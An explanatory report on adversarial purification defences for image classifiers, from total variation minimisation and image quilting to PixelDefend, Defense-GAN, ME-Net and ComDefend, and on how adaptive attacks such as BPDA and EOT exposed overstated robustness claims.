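# Image purification against adversarial examples using single-image priors, and where it stops generalising

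## What a purification defence does and how it is tested

Adversarial purification protects an image classifier against pictures that someone has altered to fool it. A separate step, the purifier, reconstructs each incoming image, and the unchanged classifier receives only the reconstruction. Since about 2017, researchers have built purifiers using methods that range from smoothing filters to large generative models. Testing purifiers has proved at least as hard as building them. A defence that keeps half of its accuracy in one experiment can keep none of it in another, even with the same dataset and the same limit on the attacker.

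### Adversarial examples

The altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible perturbation can make a deep network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation can also fool a second network trained on different data. For a classifier f and a clean image x with correct label y, an adversarial example is an image x + δ that f labels as something other than y, where the perturbation δ is no larger than the perturbation budget ε.

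The size of a perturbation is usually measured by the maximum norm, written L∞, which lets the attacker change every pixel but none by more than ε. Digital images store each colour value as one of 256 brightness levels, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to 8 levels either way (papers that scale brightness from 0 to 1 write this as 0.031). Some work instead uses Euclidean length, L2, or the number of altered pixels, L0. None of these matches human perception very well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls such budgets a highly limited picture of real attackers but still uses them, because a system that fails under one will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

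*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a small change has a large effect, starting from a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Let m be the average size of a weight. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε does not. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. If all weights have equal magnitude, the attacker's shift moves the total about √n times as far as a typical random one: 55 times for a 32×32 colour image and 388 times for a 224×224 one. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. This gives reason to hope that a purifier can work without recovering the original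 pixels exactly, as long as it disrupts the match between the pixel shifts and the signs of the weights.

Four attacks recur throughout the literature.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where L is the classifier's loss on the correct label. With ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it made one network misread 89.4% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset.
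- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget. Papers also list it as BIM or iterative FGSM, after a closely related version by Kurakin and colleagues.
- C&W, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and so trades the size of δ against a measure of how wrong the classifier's output is.
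- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, bundles two self-tuning variants of PGD, a further gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply queries the model. The user tunes nothing.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Larger models are also still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled production vision-language models by running plain PGD on publicly available image encoders.

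### The purifier and its prior

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write a defended system of this kind as f(g(x)), where f is the victim classifier and g is the purifier. They take g(x) ≈ x because the output should still be recognisable as the same picture. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. There is a trade-off between them. A purifier that returns its input unchanged does not reduce clean accuracy but removes no attack, while one that always returns a grey square removes every attack but also the information f needs to classify the image.

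To do anything in between, g needs a prior, which is an assumption about what images look like. An external prior is learned from other images. ComDefend uses this kind, training a network on clean images to learn its corrections. An internal prior comes from the one image being repaired, together with a general assumption about how images are structured, such as that stripes continue across a gap. DIPDefend uses an internal prior, fitting an untrained network to that single image. External priors work poorly on images unlike those they were learned from. Internal priors avoid this problem but draw on much less information.

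Purification is one of three common approaches to defence that Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, distinguish. Another is to detect adversarial examples and reject them. The third, adversarial training, changes the classifier itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

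The inner maximisation is an attack, which they carry out with PGD, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the attack's damage. Their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the same defence and measured 47%, so they did not reduce its accuracy any further.

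However, adversarial training with a T-step attack takes T + 1 times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, and the resulting model loses some accuracy on clean images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). The model also resists mainly the kind of perturbation it was trained on. A purifier avoids retraining, so an operator can put it in front of a classifier already in service. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) lists this advantage first. The purifier instead adds computation at inference, because g has to run on every image the system receives.

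### What the attacker knows

The easiest way to test a purifier is to attack f alone, save the adversarial images, and count how many of them the system f(g(x)) labels correctly. This is a defence-unaware attack. The attacker chooses δ to make f misclassify x + δ, but the score depends on f(g(x + δ)), so the test measures whether g disrupts perturbations that were not designed to survive it. The result is useful if real attackers are unaware of the purifier.

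Carlini, Athalye and colleagues think there is no justification for assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence. They borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the opponent knows how the mechanism works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. A purification defence can therefore keep secret the fresh random numbers it draws at test time, but not the purifier's code. They call success against an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum" and judge a defence by adaptive attacks, which the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, with complete knowledge of g and f and no restriction beyond the agreed budget.

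To run PGD on the whole chain f(g(x)), an adaptive attacker needs its gradient. Purifiers often make this gradient unavailable or unreliable, sometimes without their designers intending it. The purifier may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, make random choices that differ between runs, or loop so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues call all of these obfuscated gradients. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual gradient-based attack can fail to find them.

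For steps without a usable derivative they introduced BPDA, backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, then replaces it with a simple stand-in when computing gradients backwards. Since g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is the identity, and the recipe reduces to one line:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at the purified image g(x)

Each step of a BPDA attack is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. One defence attacked this way was thermometer encoding, a preprocessing step that turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers had built their own attack for it, and on CIFAR-10 the encoding alone kept accuracy at about 50% against that attack at a budget of 0.031. BPDA, using a smooth approximation of the encoding, reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

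Defences that make random choices should be tested with expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker samples the defence's randomness several times, averages the gradients, and steps in the average direction, so the perturbation works for most of the draws. Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that randomly resized and padded each image before classification. Their strongest attack, over a small set of fixed patterns, left 32.8% accuracy on the images the classifier had originally got right, and they dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack with EOT and reduced that accuracy to 0%. They examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

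### Why a weak attack flatters the defence

A system is robust on an image only if no perturbation within the budget fools it. An attack tries only some of these perturbations, so it can fail on an image even when a harmful one exists. As Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A stronger attack can only lower this bound. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to get.

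The gap can be very large. Defensive distillation, a retraining method that predates the purifiers, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on 100% of images. Sometimes an attack fails for a simple numerical reason. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model so confident in its outputs that the computed gradients rounded to zero nearly everywhere, which left PGD with no usable gradient to follow. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, was enough to measure its robustness much more accurately.

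How an evaluator combines several attacks also matters. Suppose one attack fools half of the images and another fools the other half. Accuracy is 50% against each attack alone, but no image is robust to both. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image and then averaging over the images. AutoAttack combines its component attacks in a similar way. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, they measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but two, and more than 10% lower for 13.

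Even AutoAttack can be too weak a test for purifiers. Croce, Gowal and colleagues note that it was never meant for defences that run an optimisation at test time. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of purifiers that use diffusion models (generators that turn noise into images step by step), and in which PGD with EOT is the stronger test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. That conclusion now looks too strong, because *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 an ensemble of AI agents could break 37% of real research defences and 87% of simplified textbook versions. A robust accuracy figure still means little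 without knowing who ran the attack, which methods they used and how much effort they made.

### How big is the perturbation?

Papers on image reconstruction measure quality in PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between two images over all pixel values:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means the two images are closer. If an attacker changes every pixel by 8 levels, as FGSM does at the usual budget, the MSE is 8² = 64 and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255² / 64), or about 30.1 dB. PGD may change some pixels by less than the limit, so its PSNR is 30.1 dB or slightly higher. Halving the budget raises the PSNR by about 6 dB.

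Thirty decibels is also an ordinary PSNR for a photograph rebuilt from a noisy copy. The perturbation is thus about as large as a typical reconstruction error, so a purifier can remove the attack completely and still leave errors of its own that are just as large. Whether those errors affect the classification depends on their direction, which PSNR does not measure. A purified image at 29 dB may be classified correctly while another at 33 dB is still misclassified, so accuracy has to be measured directly.

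### Three meanings of "generalises"

Designers of purifiers often write that their method generalises, and they can mean three quite different things.

Saying that a purifier generalises may mean that it works against attacks not seen before. A purifier that learned to undo FGSM might fail on PGD, or on an attack that is not a bounded pixel change. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) includes an attack that optimises artificial snowfall, in which light snow in well-chosen places does more harm than heavy snow placed at random.

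Papers that say a purifier generalises may mean that it works on images from another dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that learned models tend to generalise well when new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and usually do much worse when the distribution changes. A purifier with an external prior has the same problem, called dataset shift, which internal priors are mainly meant to avoid.

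A claim that a purification defence generalises may also mean that it holds up against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes perturbations that survive purification because the attacker optimised them through a purifier. These perturbations also survive other purifiers of the same family.

Success in one of these senses implies little about success in the others. A plain blur filter, for example, has no training set, so dataset shift does not affect it, and it weakens fine-grained perturbations even from attacks its designer did not know about. But it is also differentiable, so an attacker who knows about it can compute gradients through it directly, without BPDA.

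## Smoothing, patch replacement and low-rank completion, 2017–2020

This weakness of simple filters led Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) to conclude, in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, that a good purifier should be random and hard to differentiate. They compared several image transformations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and recommended total variation minimisation and image quilting over simpler ones such as JPEG compression.

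### Total variation minimisation

Total variation minimisation throws away a random set of pixels and rebuilds the image as the smoothest one that roughly agrees with the rest. Let x be the input and M a random mask that is 1 at every pixel the method keeps and 0 elsewhere. The purified image is the z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The left-hand term measures disagreement with the kept pixels. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns in each colour channel k:

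TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,:,k) − z(i−1,:,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(:,j,k) − z(:,j−1,k)‖₂ ]

Guo and colleagues dropped each pixel with probability 0.5 and set λ to 0.03. The objective is convex and so easy to minimise, but the solver has to start from scratch for every image. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* identifies slow inference as the method's main drawback.

Suppose a strip of six pixels has brightness values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. Its total variation is 0.6, all of it from the one edge. If an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.03, the strip becomes 0.23, 0.17, 0.23, 0.77, 0.83, 0.77 and its total variation rises to 0.78, so minimising the penalty tends to flatten the ripple. The edge adds the same amount to the penalty whether it is sharp or spread out into a ramp, which is why this method damages edges less than a blur does. But if the attacker adds 0.03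 to all six pixels, the total variation stays at 0.6 and the objective does not counteract the change.

As an internal prior this is very simple: it assumes only that natural pictures contain little fine-scale variation.

### Image quilting

Image quilting uses an external prior, a bank of clean patches. Guo and colleagues cut one million 5×5-pixel patches from ImageNet training images. To purify a new image, the method moves across it on a grid, finds the clean patches closest to each part, and pastes in one of them, chosen at random from the ten closest in most of the experiments. It then trims the overlaps to hide the seams.

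Every pixel of the output therefore comes from an image the attacker never modified. This guarantee is limited because the attacker's image still determines which patches are closest.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, an unmodified classifier correctly classified 30–40% of adversarial images after either method was applied, compared with 76% of clean, untransformed images. Accuracy with quilting barely changed as the attacks grew stronger, but quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean images. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), Prakash and colleagues call this loss the biggest obstacle for most defences of this kind.

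Guo and colleagues got much better results when they retrained the classifier on transformed images. Clean accuracy was 66% with total variation minimisation and 70% with quilting. They also attacked the retrained networks directly, without including the transformation in the attack. Under perturbations averaging 6% of the image's Euclidean length, accuracy was 31–48% with total variation minimisation and 31–40% with quilting. A network adversarially trained on FGSM examples reached 69% against FGSM but only 2% against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

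Guo and colleagues' main claim was that their best defence eliminated 60% of "grey-box" attacks and 90% of "black-box" ones. The grey-box attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the transformation, and the black-box attacker computed the perturbations on a different network. Both are defence-unaware attacks in this report's terminology. Guo and colleagues also argued, without testing it, that the defence would also hinder attackers who knew about the transformation, because the solver and the patch lookup are hard to differentiate and the attacker has to find one perturbation that works for every random draw.

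### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

A bank of patches is a crude record of what clean images look like. Two other purifiers from the same period used a generative model instead, a network trained to produce images like those in a whole dataset.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the values before it, in reading order. Multiplying these predictions together gives a probability for the whole image:

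p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

They trained the model on clean images only and found that it gave adversarial examples much lower probabilities than clean ones, whichever attack had produced them. PixelDefend therefore looks for the most probable image close to the input:

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

Solving this exactly would take far too long, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the image less probable. Song and colleagues therefore used a greedy procedure that goes through the image value by value and picks the brightness with the highest probability under the PixelCNN within the allowed range. On CIFAR-10 the range was 16 levels either way, twice the attacker's usual limit of 8.

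PixelDefend raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack tested, at a budget of 8/255, from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Combining PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier gave about 70% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 32% for the best defence measured without PixelDefend.

Their own random-noise baseline casts doubt on this reasoning. Noise of the same size also made images much less probable, yet the unprotected classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right. Low probability therefore doesn't explain why adversarial examples are harmful, and raising it need not remove the harm.

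Defense-GAN, from Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, goes further and discards the input image entirely. It relies on a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short vector of numbers z into an image. After training on clean images, G can draw only things that resemble them. The defence looks for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂²

and passes G(z) to the classifier in place of x. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. The number of steps matters in an awkward way. More steps improve accuracy on clean images, but past a certain point they lower it on attacked ones, because G begins to reproduce part of the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that the right number may be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

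Defense-GAN's tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, including its random starting points. Across four classifiers, Defense-GAN kept 96–99% accuracy on MNIST digits under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, and 63–90% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing.

In the same paper, accuracy was lower when the FGSM attacker knew less. It was 88–94% on MNIST and 37–59% on Fashion-MNIST when the attacker knew neither the classifier nor the defence and worked from a substitute network. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less. Athalye and colleagues list this reversal among the symptoms of obfuscated gradients.

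### The attacks of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested all of these defences with attackers who knew about them. For Guo and colleagues' transformations, they first reproduced the original result, in which the strongest transformations kept over 60% accuracy against perturbations with 1% of the image's L2 norm, the smallest budget in the original paper. They then ran a targeted attack combining BPDA and EOT, which reduced accuracy to 0% and made the model assign every image to a wrong class chosen in advance. After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, they noted that quilting may hold up better if the attacker lacks full information about the exact quilting process.

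Total variation minimisation also failed on smaller images. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a later purifier, tested it against BPDA on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 14.7% after 7 attack steps, 5.1% after 20 and 0.4% after 100, so an evaluation that stopped at 7 steps would have overstated the defence's robustness.

Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths away the resulting speckle, did no better. Like total variation minimisation, it combines randomness with an internal prior. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with a perturbation budget of 4/255, a stricter limit than the original paper used.

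PixelDefend did test an attack on the complete system. It unrolled the PixelCNN's steps into one very deep network and ran an iterative attack through it, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. The attack took ten hours to generate 100 images, none of which fooled the defence. The paper also argued that perturbations which make an image more probable have little in common with those that cause misclassification, because the PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately.

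BPDA avoids the difficulty because the attacker only has to run PixelDefend forwards. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9% at the same budget. They had to run the real purifier at every step, because using a stand-in for both the forward and backward passes did not work at all. PixelDefend added nothing when they put it in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

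### Why Defense-GAN's 55% was not reassuring

The same kind of attack succeeded less than half the time against Defense-GAN, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues still judged the principle unsound, because even a defence that worked exactly as intended would be vulnerable.

In theory, Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that G can draw. Suppose the attacker's image is already one that G can draw. The closest such image is then the attacker's image itself, and a perfect purifier would pass it on unchanged. So the question is whether G can draw images that look like a given digit but that the classifier misreads. Athalye and colleagues searched for them by minimising

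‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

over z, where ℓ is small when the classifier makes a mistake and c sets the balance between the two terms. The gradient has to pass through G only once, so it doesn't vanish. They found such an image every time, in under a minute each. The perturbations had to be only about 1.5 times as large as those that fool a classifier with no defence.

These images did not defeat the real Defense-GAN. Its search is inexact, so it returns an image slightly different from the one it received, and this difference often undid the attack. Part of the accuracy that Defense-GAN kept therefore came from the inexactness of its search. A better search would have brought its accuracy closer to that of the ideal purifier, which Athalye and colleagues put at 0%.

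*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) was the first to break the defence as built, in a 2019 revision. Its attack also searched among the images that G can generate, but scored each candidate by how badly the classifier did on average after small random shifts of that image. This favoured adversarial images with enough margin to survive the defence's inexact search. Under the budget and settings that had previously left accuracy at 55%, the new attack reduced it to 3%. With Defense-GAN's original settings, accuracy fell to 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still cites this attack as the one that broke Defense-GAN.

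Jalal and colleagues used their attack to train the classifier, alongside ordinary adversarial training, rather than repairing the projection. On MNIST, this raised robust accuracy from the previous best of 91.9% to 96.3% at an L2 budget of 1.5.

### ME-Net: completing a low-rank matrix

Yang and colleagues designed ME-Net with these failures in mind and evaluated it with BPDA from the start. Like total variation minimisation, it drops random pixels and fills the gaps using an internal prior, but that prior is low rank rather than smoothness.

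A greyscale image is a matrix of brightness values. Singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a weighted sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. The weights are called singular values, and the number of nonzero weights is the matrix's rank. Stripes, flat backgrounds and large blocks need few patterns, while irregular fine texture needs many. Yang and colleagues counted how many singular values it takes to capture 90% of an image's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). It took fewer than 5 for the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, and around 10 for Tiny-ImageNet images, which are 64 pixels wide.

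ME-Net places the three colour channels side by side in one wide matrix, sets random pixels to zero, and estimates the full matrix from what remains. It can use any of several estimation methods. Universal singular value thresholding (USVT) computes the decomposition and discards every pattern whose singular value is small. Nuclear-norm minimisation looks for the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values that still roughly matches the kept pixels. A faster variant called Soft-Impute turns this into a penalty, and minimises

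½ · Σ (M̂ᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)² + λ · ‖M̂‖∗

where X is the masked image, M̂ the estimate, and ‖M̂‖∗ the sum of its singular values. The first sum runs over the kept pixels only. (Tensor networks, which some later purifiers use, extend the low-rank idea to arrays with more than two dimensions.)

A 2×2 image is enough to see what thresholding can and cannot remove. Let all four pixels equal 1 and keep all of them. The only nonzero singular value is 2. Now add a small checkerboard:

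[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + 0.1 · [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] = [[1.1, 0.9], [0.9, 1.1]]

The singular values are now 2 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 discards the 0.2 and restores the original image exactly. If the attacker instead adds 0.1 to every pixel,

[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + 0.1 · [[1, 1], [1, 1]] = [[1.1, 1.1], [1.1, 1.1]]

there is a single singular value of 2.2, and the change survives in full. Both perturbations alter each pixel by 0.1, so a per-pixel budget treats them as equal.

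The nuclear-norm penalty gives much the same result. When no pixels are missing, it lowers every singular value by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.5, every pixel becomes 0.75 in the checkerboard image and 0.85 in the brightened one. The penalty removes the checkerboard but keeps the full 0.1 of brightening, and it darkens both images.

ME-Net changes the classifier as well as its input. For every training image, Yang and colleagues generated ten masks, completed each masked copy, and trained the classifier on the results. At test time, the system draws one new mask per image.

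On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ME-Net's reported accuracy was 40.8% after 1,000 steps of BPDA, without adversarial training. PixelDefend had kept 9%. With adversarial training added, ME-Net kept 52.8%, against 45.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on the same type of network. The reported rise in clean accuracy, from 93.4% to 94.9%, came from a less robust version of ME-Net, which kept 80–100% of the pixels and retained only 23.5% accuracy after 100 attack steps. The most robust version kept 40–60% of the pixels and scored 89.2% on clean images.

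### Averaging over the masks

ME-Net's evaluation had accounted for the attacks of 2018, which is partly why Tramèr and colleagues selected it. They wanted to know why adaptive attacks had failed against ME-Net after succeeding against such similar defences.

Yang and colleagues had written two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One computed a perturbation for the reconstructed image and applied it to the original. The other followed the 2×2 example in restricting the perturbation to the image's strongest singular patterns, where thresholding should not remove it. Neither did better than plain BPDA, and the restricted attack was much worse, leaving 64.9% accuracy. Confining the perturbation to a few patterns apparently hurt the attack more than it helped. Tramèr and colleagues took these results as evidence that the custom attacks were poorly chosen, since a well-chosen adaptive attack should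 beat a generic one.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected the random masks instead. Yang and colleagues had tried to account for the masks by restarting the attack several times, but the steps are just as noisy after each restart. Tramèr and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging the gradient over 40 masks at every step. Their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were as follows.

| Version of ME-Net | BPDA alone | BPDA, averaged over 40 masks |
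|---|---|---|
| USVT, ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| USVT, adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Nuclear norm, ordinary training | 41% (Yang and colleagues' own figure) | 13% |

The adversarially trained version did worse than adversarial training without a purifier, which gives the same type of network over 40% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because the classifier was trained against BPDA without averaging, which is a weak attack. They did not test an adversarially trained nuclear-norm version because training one would have taken about ten years of processor time.

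They also found that USVT hardly reconstructed the images. On CIFAR-10, its output was nearly identical to the masked image, with the holes still in it. Low rank can therefore explain little of the robustness, at least for this version, which was closer to a system that deletes random pixels. Whether some inputs were misclassified depended on which mask was drawn, and this may also have made attacks harder.

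In their most informative test, Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing and attacked ME-Net's classifier by itself. They could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, although it had seen no adversarial examples in training. An ordinarily trained network drops to 0% at this budget. Most of the 15% accuracy that the full USVT system kept may therefore come from training on masked and reconstructed images, and only about five points from purifying the input at test time. Anyone protecting a classifier already in service would have to retrain it to get the benefit of that training. Yang and colleagues trained a new classifier for every dataset they used, and stopped at Tiny-ImageNet because training from scratch on anything larger would have taken too much computation.

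## ComDefend and other correctors trained on clean images, 2018–2022

*ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018) purifies an image by compressing it to half its size and rebuilding it. Jia and colleagues expected the perturbation to be redundant detail that compression would throw away. They trained the purifier on clean images alone. Unlike ME-Net, it doesn't need a retrained classifier.

### How ComDefend works

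A colour pixel normally takes up 24 bits, eight each for red, green and blue. ComDefend reduces this to 12 bits and then restores the three colours:

1. A compressor network of nine convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters, reads the image. The number of channels grows from 3 to 256 and then shrinks to 12, so the compressor outputs 12 numbers for each pixel position.
2. During training, the system adds random Gaussian noise to these numbers.
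3. A sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Rounding turns each result into a 0 or a 1, which gives the 12 bits.
5. A reconstructor network, also with nine layers, turns the 12 channels back into three colour channels.

The noise is there to make the rounding harmless. Without it, the compressor learns to store information in values between 0 and 1, and rounding then destroys most of the picture. Suppose the compressor outputs 0.5, which the sigmoid would turn into 0.62 without noise. Jia and colleagues set the noise variance to 20, so a typical draw shifts the output by about 4.5 in either direction. The sigmoid then returns 0.99 or 0.02, and the stored value is lost. An output of 15 survives, because the sigmoid returns almost exactly 1 for both 10.5 and 19.5. The compressor therefore learns to produce large positive and negative numbers,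 which the sigmoid turns into values close to 1 or 0.

Both networks learn together by minimising

(1/2N) · Σ ‖Rec(Com(x) + φ) − x‖² + λ · ‖Com(x)‖²

where x is a clean image, N the number of images, Com the compressor, Rec the reconstructor and φ the noise. (The formula leaves out the sigmoid.) The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The penalty on the right is meant to produce codes with more zeros, but it seems to matter little. Averaged over eight noise settings, a classifier got 90.4% of reconstructed CIFAR-10 training images right with no penalty and 90.6% with the chosen λ of 0.0001.

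The choice of 12 bits also looks fairly arbitrary. Reconstruction quality was 31.0 dB with 8 bits, 31.8 dB with 12, 28.8 dB with 14 and 31.0 dB with 16. More bits should not make the reconstruction worse, so these differences probably come from how well each training run went. Even 31.8 dB corresponds to a typical error of 6.6 brightness levels per colour value, not much less than the 8 levels by which attackers are usually allowed to change each value.

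ComDefend processes large images patch by patch, so a network trained on 32×32 images can be applied to photographs of any size. It is also faster than HGD, an earlier denoiser that works on the whole image, taking 1.2 seconds per image against 2.7 in Jia and colleagues' measurements.

### Why compression might remove a perturbation, and why it might not

The compressor can't store everything in 12 bits per pixel, so it is trained to keep the information that helps most in rebuilding clean images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so it can save bits by encoding them together. If a perturbation has a pattern that clean images rarely contain, reserving bits for that pattern would have helped little during training.

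Nothing in ComDefend's loss requires a clean image and its attacked version to get the same code. Jia and colleagues say they hope the two codes will be as similar as possible, but they train the networks only on clean images. Adding noise during training doesn't guarantee similar codes either, because the noise enters after the compressor, while an attack's perturbation enters before it. The compressor can make the noise relatively small by multiplying all its outputs by ten, but this also multiplies the perturbation's effect on those outputs by ten.

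A much cruder way to reduce each pixel from 24 bits to 12 shows how compression can fail. It keeps only the four highest bits of each colour value, which rounds the value down to a multiple of 16. If an attacker raises a value from 100 to 108, both round to 96 and the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a value from 107 to 115, they round to 96 and 112, so the change doubles from 8 to 16. If the original values are spread evenly, half of them cross a boundary and the average change is still 8. The attack is then about as strong as it was before compression against a linear classifier that adds up thousands of pixels.

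Something similar happens with deep classifiers, although they are not linear. *DISCO* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022), a paper on a later purifier, reports CIFAR-10 accuracy under a defence-unaware AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracy was 1.0% with bit-depth reduction and 50.7% with JPEG compression, which, unlike bit-depth reduction, exploits the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Whether compression helps therefore depends on which information it discards.

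Jia and colleagues also argued that compression leaves an attacker fewer images to choose from, but they miscounted. They put the number of possible 32×32 images at 32 × 32 × 2²⁴, or about 17 billion, which adds the possibilities for each pixel instead of multiplying them. Each of the 1,024 pixels can independently take 2²⁴ values, so there are (2²⁴)¹⁰²⁴ = 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ images. Likewise, with 12 bits per pixel there are 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible codes, not 32 × 32 × 2¹². Even the correct count doesn't support the argument. An attacker who may shift each of the 3,072 colour values by up to 8 levels has about 17³⁰⁷², or 2¹²⁵⁵⁷, images to choose from around a single picture. There are more of these images than codes, so many of them must share a code, but the harmful ones need not share one with the clean picture.

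### ComDefend's results on CIFAR-10

Jia and colleagues tested ComDefend with a ResNet-50 classifier at budgets of 2, 8 and 16 levels. The last column shows results for a classifier retrained on ComDefend's reconstructions.

| Attack | No defence | ComDefend at test time | ComDefend with retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| FGSM | 39 / 20 / 18% | 86 / 84 / 83% | 89 / 89 / 87% |
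| BIM | 8 / 0 / 0% | 78 / 41 / 34% | 84 / 47 / 40% |
| DeepFool | 21 / 1 / 1% | 88 / 88 / 88% | 90 / 90 / 90% |
| C&W | 17 / 0 / 0% | 89 / 87 / 87% | 91 / 90 / 90% |

ComDefend loses only one point of clean accuracy, and most of its other figures look excellent. But DeepFool and C&W both search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so their images lie just past the decision boundary, and almost any disturbance can push them back. These attacks don't need a larger budget, which would explain why ComDefend's accuracy hardly changes between budgets of 2 and 16. FGSM uses its whole budget but takes only one step.

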